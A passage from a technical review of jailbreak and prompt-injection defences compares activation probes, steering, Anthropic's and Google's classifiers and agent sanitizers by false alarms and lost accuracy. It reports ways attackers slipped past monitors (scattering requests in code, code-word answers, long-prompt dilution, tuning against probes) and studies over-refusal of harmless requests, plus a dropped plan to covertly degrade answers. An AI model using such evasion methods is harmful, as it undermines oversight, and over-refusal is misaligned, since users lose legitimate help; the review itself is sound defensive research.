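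Liu and colleagues measured wrongful refusals on 200 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and XSTest's 250 safe but dangerous-sounding prompts. Without a defence, Vicuna refused none of the Alpaca prompts and 37% of the XSTest prompts. TrajGuard added no refusals on Alpaca and raised the XSTest rate by 1.5 percentage points. Llama Guard 3, which read only the prompt, raised the XSTest rate by 8.4 points. Liu and colleagues did not test a defence that transforms the input.

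TrajGuard's low rate of false alarms is mostly due to the judge. Without it, wrongful refusals rose by 18.4 percentage points over the two sets. Liu and colleagues report that the detector called the judge an average of 0.06 times per Alpaca prompt and 0.47 times per XSTest prompt. The detector alone could therefore have blocked at most 12 of the 200 Alpaca prompts, or 6%. If the 18.4 points apply to all 450 prompts together, that is about 83 extra refusals, at least 71 of them on XSTest. The detector alone would then have blocked about 30% of the XSTest prompts.

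The judge also accounts for nearly all the extra time. The detector alone added 0.8 milliseconds per answer, and the two together added 190. They form a cascade, in which the detector screens everything using little compute and passes only doubtful cases to the judge, which uses more. Calling the judge every 40 tokens, with no detector, added 750 milliseconds.

An attacker with full access to a monitor can tune prompts against it. Liu, He and colleagues tried this in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*. Against a probe that reads one layer, the attack succeeded every time, after 13 steps on average. A monitor that reads several layers resisted better, but the attack's success rate still rose from 17% to as much as 58%. Low success rates for ordinary jailbreaks may therefore overstate a monitor's protection against a well-informed attacker.

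### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, found a similar gap between ordinary and dangerous-sounding prompts. They trained simple probes on 100 malicious prompts and 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, using three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The probes separated the two groups accurately, but when tested on 100 toxic-looking harmless prompts from OR-Bench, they classified these much like the malicious ones.

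They conclude that models struggle to tell dangerous-sounding harmless prompts from malicious ones, because the activations overlap. Their experiment doesn't establish this. They removed ordinary prompts that a model would wrongly refuse, so the probes saw no dangerous-sounding harmless prompts in training. A probe can do well on such data by detecting dangerous subjects or words, but it will then flag a programmer's question about how to kill a child process. The plot that shows the overlap also has only two dimensions, which for Llama-3-8B capture 47% of the variation in the activations, so the groups may be easier to separate in the other dimensions.

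Better training data seems to help. In *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor called MLPM on WildGuardMix, a dataset that includes harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. At each layer, MLPM compares the activations at the prompt's last token with the averages for safe and for harmful prompts, again using the Mahalanobis distance. It then combines the results from each layer using learned weights, many of which are zero. MLPM adds less than 0.001% to the computation needed to process a prompt.

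On XSTest, MLPM reached an F1 score of 97.4% with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and 92.2% with Qwen3-8B. Given the size of XSTest, these scores mean that MLPM flagged at most 10 safe prompts with Llama (4%) and 33 with Qwen3 (13%). It would have flagged that many only if it also caught every unsafe prompt. These results are only loosely comparable with the OR-Bench result, because the prompts differ and those from OR-Bench may be harder. Still, the activations of at least some models seem to contain enough information to recognise many of the safe prompts as harmless.

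MLPM raised false alarms more often on harder prompts. Chrabąszcz and colleagues report that it flags about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. On the harmless prompts in the WildGuardMix test set, blocking the prompts it flagged raised wrongful refusals by 3.4 points on Llama-3-8B, 4.3 on Mistral-7B and 4.0 on Qwen3-8B, but only 0.1 on OLMo2-7B. This test set comes from the same collection as the training data, so results on other difficult prompts may be worse.

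An average false positive rate (FPR) over easy prompts can therefore understate the performance loss. Suppose a monitor flags 0.5% of ordinary harmless requests and 30% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Its overall FPR is 0.8% in a general assistant where one harmless request in 100 sounds dangerous, and 10.3% in a service for security engineers where a third of harmless requests sound dangerous. The invented model with 80% accuracy would lose 0.6 points of accuracy in the first service and 8.3 in the second. Testing on PIQA or Alpaca would give an estimated FPR of about 0.5% for both.

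A false alarm makes no difference to the user if the model would have refused anyway. Zhang and colleagues found that, without any added defence, Llama-3-8B refused 65% of a harder OR-Bench set, while Qwen2.5-7B refused only 19%. A monitor that blocked the whole set would therefore remove answers to the other 35% of prompts on Llama and 81% on Qwen. The same monitor can block more answers from a model that is better at recognising harmless requests.

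### Steering every request

AlignTree measures how far the activations point in the refusal direction. Steering uses a direction of this kind to change them:

h′ = h + αr

The model then continues from h′ instead of h. The number α sets the size of the change, which is the same whether the user asks for bomb-making instructions or dinner ideas.

A developer can also steer with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The developer finds a feature that is active when the model refuses, and fixes it at a high value c. If the feature's normal value is f and its direction in the activations is d, the change is

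h′ = h + (c − f)d

Most SAE features are zero at any given token, so the refusal feature's value f will usually be zero on a harmless prompt, and the push will be the full c × d. The push is smaller on a harmful prompt that already activates the feature. This kind of steering therefore tends to change the activations most on harmless prompts, where it is least needed.

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. They collected the features that were active while the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail, and chose the one that most reliably increased refusals of other harmful requests. They then fixed that feature's activation at 10 or 12 on every input. For comparison, they tried a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before it answered.

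The table gives percentages. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems.

| Setting | Harmful prompts refused (WildGuard) | Multi-turn ASR | Safe prompts refused: WildGuard | Safe prompts refused: XSTest | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3 | 55.9 | 6.0 | 21.6 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| System prompt | 69.5 | 29.4 | 18.1 | 55.2 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Feature at 10 | 90.7 | 42.7 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
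| Feature at 12 | 96.0 | 32.6 | 68.4 | 45.6 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

Steering made the model refuse far more harmful prompts, but it also lowered accuracy on questions unrelated to safety. At a steering strength of 10, which O'Brien and colleagues considered the best balance, the model lost about 15% of its correct answers on both MMLU and GSM8K. At 12, it lost 48% of its correct answers on MMLU and 57% on GSM8K. The model refused none of the benchmark questions, so steering must have made its answers less accurate.

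By the break-even formula, steering at 10 lowers these scores as much as a monitor that blocks 15% of harmless questions. It also raises wrongful refusals on XSTest prompts, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", from 22% to 36%.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that features involved in refusal may be entangled with general capabilities. Alternatively, any push of this size may take the activations outside the range that later layers can handle. Pushing equally hard along an unrelated feature would help distinguish the two explanations.

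The system prompt hardly affected accuracy and reduced multi-turn attacks slightly more than steering at 12. Its main drawback was wrongful refusals, which rose to 55% on XSTest. A defence that adds text to the input can therefore harm accuracy less than one based on interpretability research, though this comparison covers one small model from 2024.

### Steering only after an alarm

Conditional steering changes the activations only when a detector flags the request. An unflagged request gets the model's normal answer, so the loss formula for monitors applies with one change. If M′(x) is the steered model's answer to a harmless request x, then

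L(conditional steering) = P(flag) × E[u(M(x)) − u(M′(x)) | flag]

P(flag) is again the FPR. Suppose the invented model has an accuracy of 80% and steering makes it lose 15% of its correct answers. Steering every request then lowers its score by 12 points. Steering only the 5% of harmless requests that a detector wrongly flags lowers it by 0.6 points (0.05 × 12), while blocking them would lower it by 4 points (0.05 × 80). Conditional steering can therefore lower the score less than blocking does, if the steered model still answers many of the wrongly flagged requests correctly.

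Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared these options on the WildGuardMix test set, using MLPM as the detector. They derived the steering direction from 5,000 harmful and 5,000 safe responses. Each cell of the table shows the attack success rate (ASR), then the share of harmless prompts refused, both in per cent.

| Response | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 36.2 / 2.5 | 78.3 / 1.9 | 20.8 / 5.9 | 50.5 / 2.2 |
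| Steer every prompt | 35.9 / 53.8 | 40.5 / 18.7 | 18.6 / 8.2 | 47.8 / 3.8 |
| Steer flagged prompts | 44.6 / 4.7 | 45.9 / 3.6 | 19.4 / 6.5 | 48.7 / 2.5 |
| Refuse flagged prompts | 15.5 / 5.9 | 15.9 / 6.2 | 14.6 / 6.0 | 18.3 / 6.2 |

Steering every prompt made Llama refuse more than half of the harmless ones and gave almost no protection. Steering only flagged prompts kept wrongful refusals on all four models within about two points of the undefended rate. This supports the formula's prediction that the performance loss depends on how often the detector is wrong. These figures don't include answers that steering made worse without causing a refusal, so they may understate the loss.

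Refusing the flagged prompts protected every model better than steering them did. On Llama, conditional steering raised the ASR from 36.2% to 44.6%, while refusing everything that MLPM flagged lowered it to 15.5%. The attacks that still succeeded under refusal must be ones that MLPM missed. If MLPM missed the same attacks in each test, flagged attacks accounted for 20.7 points of the ASR without steering and about 29 with it, so steering Llama along this direction made them more likely to succeed.

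Conditional steering also can't stop an attack that the detector misses. Its main advantage over blocking is that wrongly flagged users still get an answer, but that benefit was small in this test. On Llama, it prevented wrongful refusals for 1.3% of harmless prompts, but the attack success rate was 29 points higher than with blocking.

### Other methods that go beyond reading

The label "interpretability-based" covers steering and some forms of retraining as well as monitors that only read activations, so a defence with this label may change the model's answers. A defence that looks like a monitor may also steer the model. Goren and colleagues describe an earlier defence that uses the refusal direction to detect harmful prompts and then adds that direction to the activations. Its performance loss on harmless requests depends on the detector's false positive rate and on how much steering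 changes the answers.

Retraining a model to change its activations can affect every request, even though nothing intervenes while the model runs. Zhang and colleagues tested one such method, RB, on Llama-3-8B. It reduced the average attack success rate from 13.7% to 5.5%, but raised refusals from 40% to 76% on three sets of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. Their own method, which gives less weight in training to malicious examples that resemble such prompts, reduced the original model's attack success rate to 8.6% and its refusals to 25%. The training data included 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, which also supplied one of the three test sets, but refusals also fell on FalseReject, from 44% to 25%. Retraining can therefore make a model both safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests, but each retrained model needs its own tests of answer quality.

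## Probes in use at Anthropic and Google

The monitors described so far ran on open models and mostly on benchmark prompts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind have both built probes for models with very large numbers of users and tested the probes partly on real requests. Almost all real requests are harmless, so even a probe with a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% would probably block far more harmless requests than attacks.

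### Anthropic's text classifiers of 2025

Anthropic's earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), used two language models and no probe. One model screened the prompt, and the other screened the answer as Claude wrote it and could stop it at any token. Anthropic trained both on synthetic conversations generated from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics. The constitution for chemical weapons, for example, allows Claude to explain the chemistry of batteries but not to help anyone produce a nerve agent.

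Like probes, these classifiers leave the prompt and the model unchanged, so they lower performance only by blocking requests. Sharma and colleagues ran the chemical-weapons version on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With so few cases, the true rise could be between about 0.2 and 0.55 points. Some of the 19 may also have been real attempts to get forbidden information, in which case the false-positive rate is lower than 0.38%.

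The figure depends heavily on what the classifiers have to catch and how strict they are. A version that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break an early prototype, which refused about 44% of traffic. That refusal rate was too high for a commercial product, so the prototype's resistance to attack is weak evidence of what a usable system can do.

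Most false alarms also involved chemistry. The 0.38% version flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26% of those in GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. On 1,000 real chats about chemistry, Claude refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. By the loss formula, the invented model with 80% accuracy would lose 0.3 points on general traffic and 21 points on the graduate-level chemistry questions. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes, so part of the problem may be that small models are poor at advanced chemistry.

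Anthropic estimated that its classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude, based on its prices per token and the average length of 1,000 real exchanges (19,323 tokens of input and 607 of output). The input classifier reads the whole prompt and the output classifier reads only the answer, so about 97% of the added cost (19,323 / 19,930) comes from reading the prompt a second time. A probe avoids this cost because it uses activations that Claude already computes when reading the prompt. Later in 2025, Anthropic reported that a detector built on the protected model's own computation could work well while adding only about one layer of computation.

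### A probe that reads every layer

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that replaced this design, which the researchers had found two ways around. An attacker could scatter a harmful question across a long piece of code and have Claude reassemble it, so the input classifier missed it. An attacker could also have Claude answer in code words, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so the answer looked harmless on its own.

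Two of these attacks also lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA, from 74% to 49% under one and 32% under the other. This suggests that scrambling the input and output could greatly reduce the accuracy of even a strong model from 2025. The drops don't show how much an input transformation defence would reduce accuracy, because these attacks distort prompts and answers far more than a paraphraser would.

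Cunningham and colleagues first built an exchange classifier to catch disguised answers. This is a language model that reads each part of the answer together with the prompt, and it needed 50% more computation than the earlier pair of classifiers. They then chose a linear probe to screen most of the traffic with less computation.

Fomin's probe reads one layer at one token. Anthropic's probe reads all the layers at every token, including those of the answer. At token t, it joins the activations from all the layers into one long list, calculates a score zₜ in the usual way, and averages the scores of the last 16 tokens:

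z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

The averaging prevents a single word from raising an alarm. Suppose a student's history essay names a nerve agent, and that one token scores 8 while the 15 before it score −2. Taken alone, the token would get an attack probability of 99.97%. The average is −1.4, which corresponds to 20%. Text that is really about making the agent would score high on many tokens in a row. (That is how the probe works in training. In use, it keeps a running average in which older tokens count less, because this requires storing only one number.)

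The training labels cause another problem. Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a verdict at every token, before it knows how the exchange will end. Many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly. If the same opening leads to harm half the time, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the opening, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token by how strongly the probe suspects harm there:

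weight at t = e^(z̄ₜ) / (sum of e^(z̄) over all tokens)

If the averaged scores at three points in an exchange are −2, 0 and 3, their weights are under 1%, about 5% and about 95%. In a harmful exchange, the low score at the start adds little to the penalty, so the probe can treat a harmless opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the score of 3 is a confident false alarm and accounts for most of the penalty. This suits a monitor that runs during the answer, since one false alarm cuts off everything after it.

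Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break earlier systems. They set each detector's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, slightly more than a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 did. The probe did worse without the averaging, without the weighting, or with fewer layers.

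It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. Cunningham and colleagues don't give the rate, but it was evidently higher for scientists than the 0.1% for general conversation.

### The probe's cost and the fortyfold saving

For an example of the probe's cost, Cunningham and colleagues use Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters. They give it 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each. The probe does one multiplication and one addition for each number:

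2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations per token

The model does about 54 billion operations, by the usual rule of two per parameter, so the probe adds about 0.0007% to the computation. The addition would still be too small to notice if the model had twice as many layers.

The complete system costs more than this, because it also uses a text classifier. The probe screens every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

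final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A researcher's question about a toxin might score 2 on the probe and −4 on the classifier. The combined score is then −0.7, so a system that refuses only above zero would answer her. The combination works better than either detector alone, apparently because they make different mistakes. Two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with a text classifier's.

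In this form, the system needed about a fortieth of the computation that the exchange classifier did, but the probe accounts for only part of the reduction. Newer classifier models and more efficient software had already cut the computation to about a third. Adding a smaller text classifier that passed only about 10% of traffic to the larger one brought the total reduction to 5.4-fold. Replacing the smaller classifier with the probe cut the computation by a further factor of about eight.

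The factor of eight follows from the paper's other figures. The smaller text classifier accounted for 77% of the computation, and the probe that replaces it uses almost none, which leaves 23%. The probe also passes on about 5.5% of traffic instead of 10%, which reduces the remainder to about 13% of the original (0.23 × 0.55), or one eighth.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the whole system adds about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The 23.7% for the 2025 system was an estimate for a different Claude model, so the two percentages can't be compared exactly, but the new system clearly adds much less computation.

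### How many requests the new system refuses

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the new system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, which records what a system would have done with real requests. The system flagged 0.05% of queries. In its post, Anthropic describes this as the refusal rate on harmless queries, down 87% from the original system's 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, which includes any real attacks. The false-positive rate can therefore be at most marginally higher than 0.05%, and may be lower.

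At that rate, the invented model would lose at most 0.04 points, a hundredth of the 4 points it loses to the transformation. But the new system detects only information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whereas SmoothLLM and paraphrasing are meant to stop jailbreaks on any subject. A company that wanted equally broad protection from monitors would need several more of them, and their false alarms would add to the loss.

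The probe probably did not cause the low rate. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the 2025 design and compared it with three later ones. In the table, a jailbreak is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions about such weapons in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model.

| System | Computation relative to the 2025 design | High-risk jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Queries refused |
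|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The rebuilt 2025 design refused only 0.073% of queries, so most of the drop from 0.38% happened before Anthropic added a probe. The two systems just before the final one used only text classifiers and refused fewer queries than it did. These rates come from different periods and different Claude models, so the rise from 0.036% to 0.050% may have nothing to do with the probe. But there is no sign that reading activations reduced refusals, and its clear benefit was that it took less compute.

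The evidence that the probe made the system harder to break is also weak. Testers found one high-risk jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 against the two text classifiers. If the new system were no better, we would expect 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, with about a 48% chance of finding one or none. The test on the 7,000 recorded exchanges is stronger evidence for the probe, but the attackers in that test weren't trying to fool a probe.

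The text classifier prevents many wrongful refusals. The probe escalated about 110 queries for every one the system refused. If Anthropic had blocked everything the probe escalated, the hypothetical model would have lost 4.4 points, slightly more than the 4 points it would lose with the transformation. A probe working alone would need a much higher threshold, and would then miss more attacks.

The rate among biologists or chemists could also be much higher than the 0.05% average. The 2025 system flagged graduate-level chemistry questions almost 70 times as often as it refused general traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues don't break down the new system's refusals by field.

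*Constitutional Classifiers++* later appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, so outside reviewers have presumably examined its methods. They couldn't check the refusal rates, because only Anthropic has the traffic used to measure them.

### Google's probes and very long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read a single layer in the middle of the model and, unlike Anthropic's, cover only the user's side of the conversation. The work informed the probes that Google now uses in its public Gemini products, but the published figures are test results and don't measure how often those products block users.

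Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, enough to hold several large programs with one harmful request hidden among them. A probe that averages its score over the whole prompt will miss the request, because a few high scores barely change an average over 900,000 tokens. The simplest probe tested, a linear probe that averages in this way, missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts.

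An attention probe uses a weighted average instead. It learns which tokens are relevant and gives them larger weights, through a formula called softmax:

score = Σ e^(aⱼ) vⱼ / Σ e^(aⱼ)

where vⱼ is the score of token j and aⱼ is its relevance. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens, each with 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a prompt of 500 tokens, the request gets 98% of the total weight. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it gets only about 2%, because there are so many ordinary tokens.

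Taking the highest score in the prompt, instead of an average, avoids this dilution because the ordinary tokens around a harmful request can't lower its score. Kramár and colleagues call the method MultiMax because the probe calculates several sets of scores and adds up the highest from each.

On long prompts, the attention probe missed 88% of attacks and flagged none of the 812 harmless prompts. MultiMax missed almost none of these attacks, but it flagged 7.8% of the harmless prompts in its basic form and between 1.9% and 82% in other versions. The paper nevertheless presents MultiMax as a cure for false alarms on long prompts, which it attributes to softmax weighting.

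False alarms become more likely as prompts get longer because a probe has more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each token in a harmless prompt independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring high enough to trigger a false alarm. The chance of a false alarm is then 0.01% for a 100-token prompt and 59% for a 900,000-token prompt. The same thing can happen when a monitor checks an agent repeatedly during a long task.

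The version that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests combines the two methods by taking a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and then using the highest of these averages. Like Anthropic's probe, it can catch a short harmful passage without easily raising an alarm over one odd token. It flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts and missed 3% of the long attacks.

An attention probe can do about as well as the selected probe if its training data include long prompts. One such probe also flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts and missed 1.3% of the attacks, but training it cost 22 times as much as training the selected probe, which used only short prompts.

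### Security work that looks like an attack

The table gives error rates on each set of test prompts. The last column gives the error rates of Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when Kramár and colleagues asked it whether each prompt was an attack. The disguised attacks are harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as part of a story.

| Test prompts | Linear probe, average | Attention probe | MultiMax | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
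|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
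| Long attacks | 99.1% | 87.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 30.5% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 5.2% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Disguised attacks | 47.6% | 43.4% | 44.8% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Security engineers look for flaws in programs and study how past attacks worked, so their requests resemble those of attackers. One harmless test question is about how hackers exploited a flaw in the Apache Struts software to break into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. The selected probe flagged harmless questions like this about ten times as often as ordinary short prompts. The research monitors had similar trouble with harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

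The rates for security work are imprecise because the samples were small, only about 149 questions and 61 conversations, judging by the percentages. The 11.5% rate therefore means seven flagged conversations, and the true rate could be from about 5% to 22%. Still, every detector in the table flagged harmless security prompts several times as often as ordinary short ones.

This partly reflects a choice about whom to protect from false alarms. Kramár and colleagues measured overall error with a weighted average in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counted 25 times as much as one on harmless security work. They say they accept occasional false alarms on security work. The data they used to set the thresholds also contained no harmless security prompts, so false alarms on security engineers' work did not affect the thresholds.

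With a different threshold, the same kind of probe raised far fewer false alarms. When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a fifth of their previous weight, the selected probe's false alarms fell from 6.7% to 2.0% on security questions and from 0.7% to 0.2% on ordinary prompts. But it missed 17% of short attacks instead of 9%, and 70% of disguised ones instead of 42%. If the flagged security questions were blocked, the invented model would lose 5.4 points at the first threshold and 1.6 at the second, so the threshold determines whether the probe harms security engineers more or less than the 4-point loss from the transformation.

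Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Sending doubtful cases to a language model

Google's cascade uses two thresholds. It treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, and as an attack if the score is above the upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads and classifies only the prompts in between. Google's probe can therefore flag an attack without Flash, whereas Anthropic's probe can't refuse anything until the text classifier has also read the exchange.

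The cascade worked best when it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, with a lower weighted error than the probe alone (2.6%) or Flash alone (2.0%). The margins of error are large, though, and most of them overlap.

Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can do better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. If every prompt cost the same to check, sending 8% of them to Flash would cut the cost only about twelvefold. The test mixed short prompts with some of around 900,000 tokens, so both figures could be right if Flash mostly received short ones. They could also both be right if they describe different settings. An appendix puts the share sent to Flash at about 3%, which would cut the cost about 33-fold, but the saving is large on any of these figures.

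The cascade may not help security engineers much, because Flash flagged harmless security prompts about twice as often as the selected probe did. A second detector prevents wrongful refusals only if it can recognise the harmless requests that the first one wrongly flags. Anthropic's text classifier seems better than its probe at recognising harmless science requests. Kramár and colleagues don't report how the cascade did on security prompts alone.

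Neither company tested an input transformation defence, so a comparison has to use losses measured on other models. SmoothLLM, for example, lowered the black-box models' scores by 2.8 points on multiple choice and 9.7 points on exact instructions. If Google blocked everything its selected probe flagged, the loss would be at most 0.7 points on ordinary short prompts and up to 6.7 points on harmless security questions. A 6.7-point loss would be larger than SmoothLLM's on multiple choice.

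### Blocked and rerouted requests on newer Claude models

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has safeguards covering cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, some Claude products pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing it. According to the newsletter Natural 20, Anthropic says the rate of these fallbacks is less than 5%. This figure is an upper limit and includes real attacks, so it doesn't measure the share of harmless requests affected.

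Rerouting harmless requests lowers the average score less than blocking them if the older model can answer. The loss formula for conditional steering applies, with the older model replacing the steered one. Suppose the system reroutes 5% of harmless requests, of which the new model would have answered 80% correctly and the older one answers 70%. The average score drops by 0.5 points, compared with 4 points if the system blocked them. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that developers using Anthropic's API receive a refusal by default and have to set up a fallback themselves. A false alarm can therefore reduce performance much more for their customers than for people using Anthropic's own app.

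At launch, Anthropic acknowledged that it had deliberately made the safeguards "stricter than would be ideal" and that harmless requests sometimes triggered them. Anthropic reported in the September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 that the new model had fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. But it expected the safeguards to trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5, and to keep blocking some harmless or borderline uses, because the new model was more capable of cyberattacks and Anthropic wanted a wider margin of safety. So false alarms can become more common from one model to the next even as the classifiers improve.

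The safeguards also affect benchmark scores. Digital Applied reports that Anthropic left Fable 5 out of the ProgramBench results because the benchmark involves reconstructing a compiled program, which triggers the cyber classifiers. The blog adds that the launch announcements put asterisks on scores for "Mythos-class" models because Fable 5 passes some topics to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 is a Mythos-class model with added safeguards, so at least some of the published scores seem to come from the model without them. A security engineer who chose Fable 5 for those scores might get answers from Opus 4.8 on security tasks.

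Anthropic also briefly planned to change some requests without telling the user. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's description of a safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop other frontier AI models. Instead of refusing, the system would have made its help less effective, for instance by modifying the prompt or steering the activations. A wrongly flagged user would have received a worse answer with no sign of the change, as happens when a defence paraphrases a prompt badly. Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours and now visibly sends such requests to Opus 4.8.

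Anthropic estimated that this safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic and made all the affected requests, the safeguard would have weakened the responses to about 30% of their requests. They may well send more than 0.1% of the traffic, which would lower that percentage, but an AI laboratory or a university group could still have found the model unreliable while almost nobody else noticed a difference.

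## Agents that take many steps

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a browser, an email account or a payment system. A task may take dozens of steps. At each step the agent reads whatever the tool returns, and any web page, file or email may contain a prompt injection. A defence that gets one step wrong can ruin the whole task, whereas a user usually loses only one answer when a probe screening a conversation raises a false alarm.

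Researchers measure an agent's benign utility as the share of harmless tasks it completes. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) define success by the final state of the agent's environment, such as whether the right bill has been paid, so an agent that only explains why the bill is unpaid scores zero. They also report utility under attack, the share of users' tasks that the agent completes when an injection is present. Resisting injections is not enough on its own, because an agent that stops calling tools resists every injection but completes no tasks.

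AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, has 97 such tasks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office accounts.

### Marking untrusted text

The mildest way to change a tool output is to mark it as untrusted, a technique known as spotlighting. It has three variants:

- Delimiting puts a tag before and after the text and tells the model to obey nothing in between. *No More, No Less* (2026) uses random twelve-character tags, which an attacker would struggle to guess.
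- Datamarking puts a marker between the words or tokens of the text.
- Encoding converts the text into a code such as base64, which the model has to decode.

Delimiting leaves the text itself intact, but datamarking and encoding change it, which can cause errors when an agent has to copy something exactly. To edit a file, an agent often has to quote the passage it wants to replace. If datamarking has turned "total = price" into "total^=^price" in the agent's input and the agent quotes the marked version, the editing tool won't find that passage in the file. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) tests only delimiting because, it argues, the other two would break an agent's later reading and editing of its own files.

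Paraphrasing can do more harm, because its mistakes look plausible. Suppose a supplier's email reads, "Please pay £1,840 to account 31926819 and save the receipt in invoices/recieved." A paraphraser might write, "Pay £1,840 to the account ending 819 and file the receipt under received invoices." A person would say the meaning is the same, but the agent no longer has the full account number, and it will look for a folder that doesn't exist because the paraphraser corrected a misspelling in the folder's name. Paraphrasing can break code too, since a change of indentation can alter what a Python script does.

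### Task completion with and without the defences

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a sanitizer, which is close to a paraphraser. It is a language model that reads each tool output alongside the user's task and rewrites the output without anything that looks like an injection. The table gives their AgentDojo results with GPT-4o and those of Dhouib and colleagues with Gemma 4, a newer 12-billion-parameter open model from Google. The two teams used different injection classifiers, both of which read text. All figures are percentages.

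| Defence | GPT-4o: harmless tasks completed | Completed under attack | ASR | Gemma 4: harmless tasks completed | Completed under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 50.0 | 57.7 | 84.5 | 64.0 | 39.5 |
| Spotlighting | 71.7 | 55.6 | 41.7 | 80.4 | 55.8 | 43.9 |
| Repeating the user's request | 85.5 | 67.3 | 27.8 | 83.5 | 64.4 | 34.1 |
| Sanitizer | 74.1 | 69.2 | 0.0 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
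| Injection classifier | 41.5 | 21.1 | 8.0 | 84.5 | 42.9 | 16.1 |

On GPT-4o, the sanitizer made the agent fail 11% of the harmless tasks it would otherwise have completed, and the classifier made it fail half of them. On τ-bench, a benchmark of conversational tool use, the same classifier cut the completion rate from 51.7% to 6.9%, while the sanitizer raised it to 59.1%. A detector that often raises false alarms can evidently reduce performance far more than a model that rewrites everything.

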